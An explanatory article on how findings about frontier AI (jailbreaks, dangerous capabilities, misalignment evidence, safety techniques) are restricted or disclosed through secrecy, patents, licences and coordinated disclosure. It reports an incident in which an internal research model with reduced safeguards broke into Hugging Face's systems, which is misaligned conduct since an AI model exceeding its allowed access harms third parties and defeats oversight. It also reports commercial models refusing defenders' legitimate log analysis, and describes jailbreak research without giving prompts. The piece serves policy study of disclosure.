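# Controlling access to and disclosure of safety-relevant findings about frontier AI systems

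## What is a safety-relevant finding, and why restrict who learns of it?

A safety-relevant finding is knowledge about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or produced by one, that changes how much harm people can do or prevent. Examples include a way past a chatbot's refusals, a test result showing that a model can help a beginner with dangerous biology, and a training method that makes such help less likely. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whoever makes such a finding must decide who may learn of it and who may use it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described developers giving different information to governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public.

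### How developers build and offer a frontier model

During pre-training, a developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The result is a file of learned numbers called the weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, and further training steers it towards the answers they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

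The developer then decides how to offer the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface. That lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off an account, or repair a fault for every user at once. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and retrain them. This helps researchers, as well as organisations that could never afford to train such a model, and lets them keep sensitive data in-house. But the developer cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a repair.

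A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it is universal if it works across a wide range of requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that one crowd-sourced project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers respond by training models against known attacks, which requires concrete examples of failure. With an open-weight model, an attacker may not need a jailbreak, since retraining can remove the safeguards.

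### Five kinds of finding

A flaw in a safeguard lets people obtain help that the developer meant to block, as in the recent reported jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do harmful work when nothing stops it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in bioscience could perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks with the help of language models.

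A hazardous result is something a model has produced that is dangerous regardless of what happens to the model. For example, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and those weaknesses would still exist if both companies deleted the models.

One kind of safety-relevant finding is evidence of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an internal research model at OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards during a test of its hacking ability. The model reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

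The remaining kind of finding is a technique that makes models safer, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this filtering prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that a developer adds afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that most leading developers belong to, sorts the information its members exchange differently. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists three categories: vulnerabilities in models, threats against models, and capabilities of concern. That scheme suits companies warning one another about dangers to their own products, but it has no category for safety techniques or for flaws that a model discovers in somebody else's software.

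### Who should have which finding

Almost nobody except the developer can fix a universal jailbreak of a closed model, so telling a wider audience adds attackers without adding people who can fix it. However, a jailbreak of one model may work on a rival's, in which case several companies need to know. The argument also depends on the fix reaching users. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies already in circulation.

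A safety technique calls for nearly the opposite treatment. A developer that keeps a better data filter to itself protects its own users but leaves everyone exposed to its competitors' models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned is often an "area of mutual interest" that puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. But Bucknall and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), point out that joint safety research can also advance a rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information or create openings for harm, and that the danger differs by area. Tests for chemical or biological weapons knowledge, for instance, can draw on information that bears on national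 security.

There may also be too few defensive techniques to share. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacks more than papers on defences. If so, the published record leans towards the findings that most need care. The paper also considers the reply that a young field has to understand threats before it can defend against them, and notes that the gap should then narrow as the field matures.

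It is usually possible to disclose that a dangerous capability exists without publishing the details. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges an "attention hazard", the risk that news of a possibility prompts people to try it. The study was published anyway, with aggregate results and no operational instructions, on the ground that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts at a workshop on risk modelling similarly favoured sharing high-level insights broadly and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

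No single disclosure rule suits all hazardous results, because some reveal problems that nobody can fix quickly. A browser maker can patch a flaw in its browser, but nobody can make the human body resistant to a new pathogen in the same time.

Attackers usually gain little from evidence of misalignment, while other developers, regulators and possible victims gain a good deal. The pressure to keep such evidence secret comes mostly from the risk to the developer itself. Participants in the same workshop warned that without liability protections, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would improve everyone's awareness of risk.

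### Why knowledge is hard to reserve

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for the next person. Knowledge is the standard case. Learning of a jailbreak does not use it up, however many people hear of it, and no one can take the knowledge back once it is out. Commey makes the same observation about model weights, contrasting them with drones, another technology that let weaker parties challenge stronger ones. Drones need factories, operators and maintenance, whereas a copied file can spread without any of these. Running the model takes more than copying the file, and is expensive for the largest models.

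Acting on a finding can also reveal it. When a software company releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and work back to the flaw. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), this used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. Users therefore have less time to install the patch before an attacker can exploit the flaw.

Someone might try to control three separate things: a finding, the model that could produce it again, and the use of the finding. For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at this work. Mozilla can keep the details of each flaw private until users have the patch. Anthropic can decide who gets to run the model. A provider that sees someone using a model to attack browsers can block the requests or close the account,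 and the law can punish the attack.

Each of these controls can fail while the others hold. Keeping a flaw secret achieves little if outsiders can find it by running the same model on the same code. Restricting access to the model does nothing about a flaw whose details are already public. Controlling use is the most precise of the three because it leaves legitimate work alone, but it requires someone who can see the use or enforce a promise. A provider cannot see how people use a model whose weights they have downloaded. Members of the Frontier Model Forum rely on a promise to use what they learn from one another only for listed safety and security purposes.

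### What secrecy costs

Withholding a finding can deny help to attackers, but it also denies help to defenders, independent checkers and the public. It rarely affects all these groups equally.

Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem while investigating the break-in. They had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse, and the commercial models they tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey cautions that the episode does not establish that publishing more weights would have prevented the intrusion. Hugging Face recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that defenders hold a vetted model of their own in reserve.

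Secrecy deprives independent checkers of evidence. A developer may announce that its model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test, but outsiders can do little with that figure without the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, describes such gaps as typical. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. The sample is small, only one person classified the papers, and secrecy is only one possible cause. Still, it seems reasonable to worry, as Navaie does, that if researchers can withhold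 information as hazardous without documenting the hazard, the exception becomes a cover for hiding whatever is inconvenient.

Vetting applicants instead of denying everyone access has its own drawbacks. The US National Institutes of Health use committees to screen requests for human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that these reviews can take months, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeal is difficult or impossible. The paper still supports restricting access to the most dangerous new pathogen data, with guaranteed response times and a neutral arbiter.

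Outsiders also find it hard to tell why a developer keeps something secret. Controlled access protects subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it makes anyone safer, as Commey observes. A company can be just as self-interested when it releases weights to win a market and other people bear the harm from misuse.

### When does publishing help attackers more?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe gave this conflict its usual framing in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked the narrow question of whether publishing a piece of AI research leads to more misuse or less. Publication helps both attackers and the people who might stop them, and which group it helps more depends on facts about each.

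How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. The most capable attackers may gain nothing because they would discover it themselves, and the least capable because they cannot use it. The danger comes from attackers in between. The same questions apply to defenders, along with some harder ones: whether publication brings more people to work on a fix, whether a fix exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it.

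Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers should not assume that disclosing flaws often favours defence, an established view in computer security that the researchers had borrowed. A software flaw usually has an owner who can write and distribute a patch, but much AI research describes tools whose targets are people and institutions. For example, no vendor can issue a software update that makes people better at recognising when a model is imitating a relative's voice on the telephone.

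Later work has shifted from whether to publish to whom withholding delays, and for how long. Commey uses a formula to account for attackers' other routes to a withheld capability. If a group obtains a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, by theft, its own research or a foreign release, the chance that it has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). Releasing a capability worth *q* to that group therefore adds *q*·e^(−λt) to the value it could expect to have by then. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. Release at the outset would then add 0.39*q* for the attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders, so withholding deprives the defenders of more.

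That does not settle the matter in favour of release, because opportunistic attackers with no other route gain nearly the whole of *q*, and nobody can undo a release that goes badly. The rates are also invented for the example. Commey lists the time sophisticated attackers actually need as one of six unmeasured quantities.

Landolt and colleagues argue that the old case for disclosure is weakening even in software. Private reporting gave defenders a head start only while attackers did not already know the flaw, rediscovery was slower than patching, and turning a patch into an attack took longer than installing it. Capable AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. In their game-theoretic model, giving both sides the same AI system does not help the defender, who must test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only one working exploit. Giving the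 system to defenders first does help. The result depends on capability estimates that the researchers elicited from a panel of language models, so its direction is more reliable than its exact numbers.

Some evidence now comes from Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of large US firms for defensive work in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms without access, and found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Independent researchers also lacked access, and those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mosk could observe when vendors issued fixes, but not whether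 users installed them.

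## Can patents, trade secrets or licences reserve a finding for chosen users?

Anthropic could choose the members of Project Glasswing because it alone held the weights of Claude Mythos Preview. It needed no special legal right to turn other applicants away. Intellectual property law matters when someone else has the knowledge or the file, because the owner may be able to sue people who use it without permission. Patents, trade secrets and copyright protect different things, and a licence is the owner's permission to use what is protected, usually on conditions.

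### Patents and the duty to publish

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from the application. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description, usually 18 months after filing. In the US an applicant can ask the office not to publish the application, but the office still publishes the description if it grants the patent. A laboratory that patented a universal jailbreak would therefore make the method public.

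Nobody can patent an abstract idea, and much of machine learning is mathematics, which counts as one. The US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* made broad software patents harder to obtain and enforce, according to *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020). The US patent office has since become more welcoming. In September 2025 its appeals panel considered *Ex parte Desjardins*, an application for a way of training a model on successive tasks without destroying what it had learned earlier. The panel agreed that the application involved a mathematical concept, but found the subject eligible because the application also described an improvement in how the model itself works.

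Charles Kim, the office's deputy commissioner, wrote the decision into the examiners' manual that December. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025) also reminded examiners to check whether an application claims a particular solution or only the idea of an outcome. A laboratory could patent a specific way of making models honest, but not the general idea of doing so. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) described the office as treating machine-learning inventions more favourably than it had in years. An eligible invention can still be refused on other grounds. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that the panel left in place a separate rejection of the Desjardins application for obviousness.

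A granted patent still has narrow reach. A competitor who gets the same result by a different method does not need a licence. Patents are also national, so an owner needs one in each country where it wants to sue and cannot use a US patent to stop training done entirely elsewhere. Calvin and Leung note that the US publication does count abroad as prior art, earlier public knowledge that prevents anyone from patenting the same thing later.

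Infringement is also hard to detect when a rival copies a training method. Anyone can notice a copied chatbot feature, but a rival uses a copied training method inside its own data centre. The finished model may show no trace of it, which would leave the owner with little evidence for a lawsuit.

### What frontier developers patent

The available evidence suggests that frontier developers mostly patent things outsiders can see. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by PatentVest, a company in the patent business, counted 69 patent families (groups of filings for the same invention) owned by OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself and acquired the other 20 with two start-ups. Most of the 49 cover products, such as document editing, video generation and agents that operate a computer. Anthropic owned about 17 families but had filed only about one of them itself, also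 for a computer-using agent.

PatentVest's conclusion that OpenAI has no patents on model architecture, pre-training or alignment may be too strong. The same analysis lists six filings in a group labelled training, scaling and safety. It also describes a patent on a three-stage method that uses unlabelled video to train a model to operate a computer, and an application that includes a safety check on an agent's next action. Because of the publication delay, outsiders could not see most of what OpenAI had filed since early 2025.

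Some of the missing science is secret, but OpenAI published some of it years ago, including work on training models from people's ratings of their answers. Because those methods are public, no one can now patent them, including OpenAI. A laboratory that only wants to stop a competitor from patenting a safety technique can publish a paper describing it.

Companies also collect patents to deter lawsuits, since a firm with a large portfolio can countersue. Google's senior patent counsel likened this to "mutually assured destruction" in 2013. Calvin and Leung use this deterrent effect to explain why Google was acquiring software patents while asking the Supreme Court to make abstract ones harder to get.

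OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) promises to use the company's patents only defensively. The promise applies only if the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The patent law firm MBHB had already objected to the same wording in October 2024, in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems*. The firm argued that the last condition could cover a company that merely competes with OpenAI or criticises it. It added that a statement on a website is not a contract, that OpenAI can withdraw the promise at will, and that the promise probably would not bind anyone who bought the patents.

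Whether such a pledge is legally binding is less settled than MBHB suggests. US courts can bar a patent owner from suing someone whom the owner misled into relying on its conduct. The High Court in London has also interpreted a patent pledge, in Moderna's vaccine dispute with Pfizer and BioNTech. But OpenAI's wording would be hard to rely on because it sets no dates and depends on a vague test of behaviour. If OpenAI kept the promise, it could sue a reckless competitor for safety's sake only by arguing, under the condition MBHB objects to most, that the competitor was harming users.

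### Patenting a dangerous method to block it

A patent owner does not have to use the invention or let anyone else use it. A forum post, *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, proposes using this right to block dangerous AI techniques. Patent trolls are companies that acquire patents to sue, often without making anything themselves. An altruistic inventor could similarly be the first to devise a dangerous technique, patent it and sue anyone who uses it. The post's example is FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out a central computation in language models. According to the post, if someone had patented FlashAttention and refused to license it, AI would have been less profitable and fewer people would be working in the field. A non-profit could buy such patents from inventors willing to sell at a discount.

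The author, who disclaims any expertise in patent law, raises several problems. The patent expires after twenty years, so an inventor who is too far ahead of the field only hastens the danger. It covers one country. Secretive laboratories could use the technique without anyone finding out, and an exemption for research might protect academics. (This last worry is smaller in the US, where courts read the exemption very narrowly.)

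Commenters raised further objections. One noted that the scheme would need hundreds of millions of dollars before a large laboratory took it seriously. Another disliked its resemblance to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The most damaging objection was that the threat of patent suits might push laboratories to patent, and therefore publish, methods they now keep secret, since technology companies usually respond to such suits by building up their own patent portfolios. The author accepted that this was enough to defeat the idea for AI, but left it open for fields such as animal welfare.

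One commenter suggested avoiding dangerous research by patenting untested ideas in bulk, since US law does not require a working prototype. But an application must include instructions that a skilled person could follow, so it is likely to fail unless it is precise enough to show readers how to build the invention.

A patent owner who proves infringement also has no automatic right to a court order stopping it, under the US Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*. Owners who make no product often receive money instead. A frontier developer with billions in revenue could pay and keep using the dangerous method.

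### Szilard's secret patent

The best-known precedent for using a patent to keep a finding secret is Leo Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, realised in 1933 that an element that gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, and he applied for a patent the following spring. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, did not want the patent to become public, and saw no way to prevent that except by assigning it to the government. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, and the Admiralty accepted in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The patent stayed secret until September 1949.

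The archive calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb, but the historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees. In Katja Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he explained that Szilard did not know which nuclear reaction would work, since nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Much of the patent was wrong. Wellerstein also thinks that Szilard never expected it to stop German scientists and mainly wanted to interest the British authorities. This is broadly consistent with Szilard's own account, since he could have wanted officials to read the patent while keeping it from everyone else. In December 1938, Szilard gave up on the idea and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard about fission and reversed the request.

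Szilard's secret patent did not keep the chain reaction exclusive. In March 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published evidence that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, although Szilard had asked Joliot to hold back. The physicists' attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed at that point, according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, its scientific information office. Joliot's group did not need Szilard's patent, and a British patent would not have bound researchers in France anyway. The document stayed secret because a government had the power to withhold military inventions from publication, and the exclusive right added nothing to that secrecy. Wellerstein credits the patent chiefly with keeping Szilard interested in the problem, so that he was ready when fission was discovered.

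### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because other people do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not have to register it, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. For an AI developer, reasonable steps would include confidentiality agreements, encrypted storage for weights and limits on which staff can open a training recipe. Courts do not expect perfect security, but a company that circulated the recipe freely would have difficulty claiming it as a trade secret.

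Trade secret law protects information from people who obtain it improperly. A developer can sue an employee who takes a data filter to a competitor, or a hacker who copies the weights, and both may face prosecution. It has no claim against someone who develops the same filter independently or works it out by studying a product they bought (reverse engineering). The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the European Union's trade secrets directive, both from 2016, expressly allow independent discovery and reverse engineering, though a contract may restrict reverse engineering.

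Trade secret law does not bind people who make the same discovery themselves, because that would undermine patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for disclosing their inventions. If a secret did bind independent inventors, its holder could have an indefinite monopoly without telling the public anything, and few would bother with a patent. Independent inventors would also be liable for using ideas that they could not have known somebody else had a claim to.

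A jailbreak found by an outsider is not the developer's trade secret. The developer's terms of service may forbid such testing, but they bind the customer who accepted them and do not normally bind someone who later reads about the jailbreak. Once the method is widely known, nobody can protect it as a trade secret. US law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. This protection may not cover an employee with evidence that a model behaves dangerously, because dangerous behaviour is not necessarily illegal.

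Trade secrecy is still the protection that best fits closed models. MBHB thought that OpenAI's current models appeared to be closely held trade secrets, and such a developer has a legal remedy if someone steals the weights. But trade secrecy helps only a developer that already has the finding.

### Copyright, weights and conditions on use

Copyright protects the way someone has expressed an idea, in words or in code, but not the idea itself. Anyone may read a paper about a flaw in a safeguard and publish an explanation of the flaw in their own words. So although copyright lasts for decades, far longer than most findings about AI stay relevant, it can't reserve a finding for chosen users.

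Copyright in a model's weights is harder to claim. US copyright requires a human author and some creativity, but an algorithm sets the numbers in a trained model. Training may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not earn copyright. A developer could reply that its engineers chose the data and the training objectives, and that the algorithm was merely their tool. How far that argument would succeed is unsettled.

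Whom a licence can bind depends on whether copyright covers the model's weights. If it does, anyone who copies them needs permission and must accept the conditions attached to it. If it does not, the licence is only a contract. The developer can enforce it against the person who agreed to it, but someone who gets the file from a third party may not have agreed to any terms.

Several developers release weights under licences that forbid specific uses, such as weapons development. These terms can deter companies that care about legal risk, but they are hard to enforce against people who have downloaded a model. They can also put off legitimate users. *From prototype to deployment*, a framework for building police AI systems in the European Union, warns that licence terms can have severe legal and operational consequences for security projects.

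A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes work built on the original to pass on the same terms. The GNU General Public License (GPL), used for much free software, is the usual example. In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak proposed a version for AI whose terms might include outside audits or a promise not to race a safety-conscious project that is close to success. They acknowledged that auditing would be hard without an organisation to do it.

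Licence conditions on one part of an AI system can fail to bind the parts connected to it. Nobel (2025) describes AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, controlled by parties with competing interests. The owner of one component cannot set terms for the rest. Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextual copyleft*, propose a licence that would carry obligations from open-source training code into the resulting model. Hatta (2026) argues that copyleft is poorly suited to systems that communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The difficulty is that two programs can exchange messages without either becoming a copy of the other.

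### A "troll for good"

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE) in a 2023 article in *Science*. The scheme combines copyleft licensing with enforcement modelled on patent trolls. Schmit and Wagner explained it for general readers in *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023).

In one possible licensing scheme, a developer releases a model or dataset free of charge, on condition that users follow certain ethical rules. Users might have to assess and disclose the risks of their application, label deepfakes, or report any bias they discover. Because the licence is copyleft, the rules also apply to whatever people build from the model. The developer and many others give a central body the power to enforce their licences. Individual licensors rarely have the money or patience to pursue violations, but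 a body enforcing thousands of licences could make a business of it, as patent trolls do, while answering to the community of AI developers.

Schmit and Wagner want this body to be able to fine offenders, issue guidance and warnings, recall harmful models and reward people who report themselves or others. It could revise the rules faster than a legislature can. They expect the scheme to grow because each new participant adds to the shared models and data, which companies outside the scheme couldn't use. Government regulators might also take compliance into account in their own decisions.

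The proposal does not say who would sit on the body, where it would be based or who would decide what counts as ethical. Its legal basis is also weak. A private licensor can end a licence or sue for damages, but the power to fine third parties or recall products normally comes from legislation. If copyright does not protect the weights, the licence may not bind people who obtain copies without agreeing to it. The promised pool of shared resources would also appeal more to a small company than to a frontier developer that already has its own models and data.

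CAITE would also be poorly suited to reserving a finding, because it starts by giving the model away and its reporting duties are meant to spread knowledge of faults. It would be better used to make people who benefit from shared work disclose the problems they come across, which is useful even if the scheme cannot keep anything exclusive.

### The Broad Institute's gene-editing licences

Some biotechnology licences forbid particular uses. The Broad Institute, a research centre, holds important patents on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. When it licensed the technique to agricultural companies in 2016, it banned three uses. Rozen's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* lists them as gene drives, which spread a gene through a whole wild species; sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones each year; and most changes to tobacco plants. Monsanto accepted these terms. An earlier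 licence to Editas Medicine prohibited modifying human embryos, eggs or sperm.

Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, see several advantages in using patent licences to ban misuse. A single patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus, and often understands the technology well enough to anticipate misuse. Courts can enforce a licence's terms, but not most professional guidelines. The ban also ends with the patent, which gives legislators time to decide on something more permanent. However, a restricted licence is worth less money, and owners may not want to decide what is ethical.

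How well patent licences can restrict uses depends on how much of the field one owner controls. *Patent protection for CRISPR* identifies three groups of scientists with foundational patents. Guerrini and colleagues worried that one owner might license a use that another had banned. In agriculture, Broad and the seed company Pioneer dealt with this by offering their patents together, and their joint terms still exclude gene drives and tobacco products for human use, as Seed World reported.

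The Broad Institute reports in *Licensing gene editing systems* that it has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences and still refuses to license human germline editing, meaning changes that pass to later generations. Academic and non-profit researchers need no written licence for internal research, so the signed restrictions fall mainly on companies. Those restrictions did not bind He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese criminal court eventually punished him.

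Guerrini and colleagues also mention a plan by Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to enforce gene-drive patents against academics who fail to disclose their research plans and the safety questions those plans raise. Patents usually restrict who may use an invention, but under this plan anyone may use it provided they work in the open. The same approach could suit AI safety techniques.

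### If a laboratory patented a way to reduce deception

Suppose a US laboratory invents a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users. After *Desjardins*, it can reasonably argue that the method improves how the model itself works. It applies for a patent only in the US, and the application becomes public 18 months later.

The laboratory could now sue a US company that trains a commercial model with the method and says so. Unfortunately, the most transparent developers, who release open weights with a full account of their training, would be especially easy targets. A competitor would probably avoid a suit if it said nothing about its training or changed the method enough to fall outside the patent.

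A developer training its models in a country where the laboratory has no patent would be free to use the published instructions. US law restricts imports of goods made abroad by a patented process, but a federal appeals court decided in 2003 that this covers physical products and not information, so it is doubtful that the rule applies to a model. The US government could use the method without permission, because patent owners can claim only compensation from it. In other cases, a judge deciding whether to order a company to stop using the method must consider the public interest, which would probably weigh against an order that made the company's model more deceptive.

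Even if the laboratory succeeded in stopping other companies from using the method, no one would be safer, because those companies would have to use another method or accept a more deceptive model. The patent might earn money for further safety research, which is the usual argument for patents, but Calvin and Leung observe that AI investment grew enormously while it was still uncertain whether AI inventions could be patented. The laboratory would do more good by licensing the method to everyone for free. It could borrow Esvelt's idea and ask each user to publish test results showing how well the method worked, or to share improvements on the same terms. Calvin and Leung suggest a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which developers pool their patents and make good conduct a condition of access.

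A laboratory would have more reason to stop others from using its finding if it had discovered a training method that made models better at deception. But it would have to publish the method to get a patent, and people inclined to misuse it would be the least likely to ask for a licence.

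## How is a flaw in a model reported, scored and disclosed?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak in someone else's model usually wants the developer to fix it, and patents, trade secrets and licences don't help with that. The developer needs to learn about the jailbreak before attackers do. Most proposals for AI start from coordinated disclosure, the customary procedure for this problem in software security.

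### Coordinated disclosure in software

The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the software. The vendor confirms the flaw by reproducing it, and the two agree on an embargo, a period during which neither publishes. The vendor uses this time to write and test a patch. Once the patch is available or the embargo has ended, the researcher publishes the details and gets credit, and users can check whether they need to act.

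Vendors used to ignore many private reports, or threaten the people who sent them, and some researchers responded by publishing everything at once. The compromise was an embargo with a fixed end. The vendor gets time to fix the flaw but knows it will become public whether or not a patch is ready. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

A flaw in a shared component can affect dozens of vendors, and if one of them publishes early, attackers can exploit the flaw against the other vendors' customers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988. Its staff receive reports, identify the affected vendors, share the details with them under a common embargo and then publish an advisory, normally within 45 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure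 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that no vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

Many vendors also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. Some bounties now require a non-disclosure agreement with no end date, which removes the disclosure deadline that gave vendors a reason to hurry. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to report a flaw to a company.

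### Why a jailbreak fits the procedure badly

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, even though the two companies may share no component that CERT/CC could trace. Someone therefore has to test it on each model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the researcher has to notify every company separately. Each company has its own form and its own idea of what counts as a flaw.

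Confirming the report is also harder, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the version, how the reporter reached the model (through the website, say, or another company's product) and the reporter's location, since laws differ.

A software vendor can often remove a flaw by correcting the faulty code, but an AI developer usually responds to a jailbreak by training the model or its classifiers on examples. This stops that technique and perhaps similar ones. Anthropic trained a new classifier after a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the government's Center for AI Standards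 and Innovation (CAISI) verified this figure. Other techniques may still work, and a stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate requests.

The same article describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof does not show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, and that has varied a good deal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on one set of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, a result Anthropic reported in January 2026. In April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

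The embargo can be shorter for a flaw in a closed model than for a software bug, because nobody has to wait for customers to install a patch. But if the repair is partial, attackers could build on a published method, and a rival's model may have no repair at all. It therefore makes sense to announce fairly soon that a jailbreak existed and how serious it was, but to withhold the prompts for longer than a software researcher would withhold the details of a bug.

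### Legal protection for testers

Security researchers can often test a copy of a program on their own computers, but a closed model runs on the developer's machines, under terms of use that forbid asking for harmful material. A tester who breaks those terms can lose the account or face a legal claim. Many software vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who follow the vendor's disclosure policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not protect people who test for jailbreaks, because the policies often exclude jailbreaks.

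In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. It is unclear whether getting a chatbot to write something harmful counts as security research.

If a model produces a sexual image of a child, keeping the image as evidence or attaching it to a report can be a crime, and good faith may be no defence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

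### Where a researcher could send a report in 2026

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several frontier developers. They argue for reform, and their account draws partly on their own dealings with the companies. As of August 2026, they knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

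Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had vulnerability programmes, these excluded jailbreaks and focused on problems such as stolen data and broken logins. Google's exclusion is only partial, since its programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, according to Longpre and colleagues. It sends content violations elsewhere, including the classic jailbreak in which a model gives dangerous instructions.

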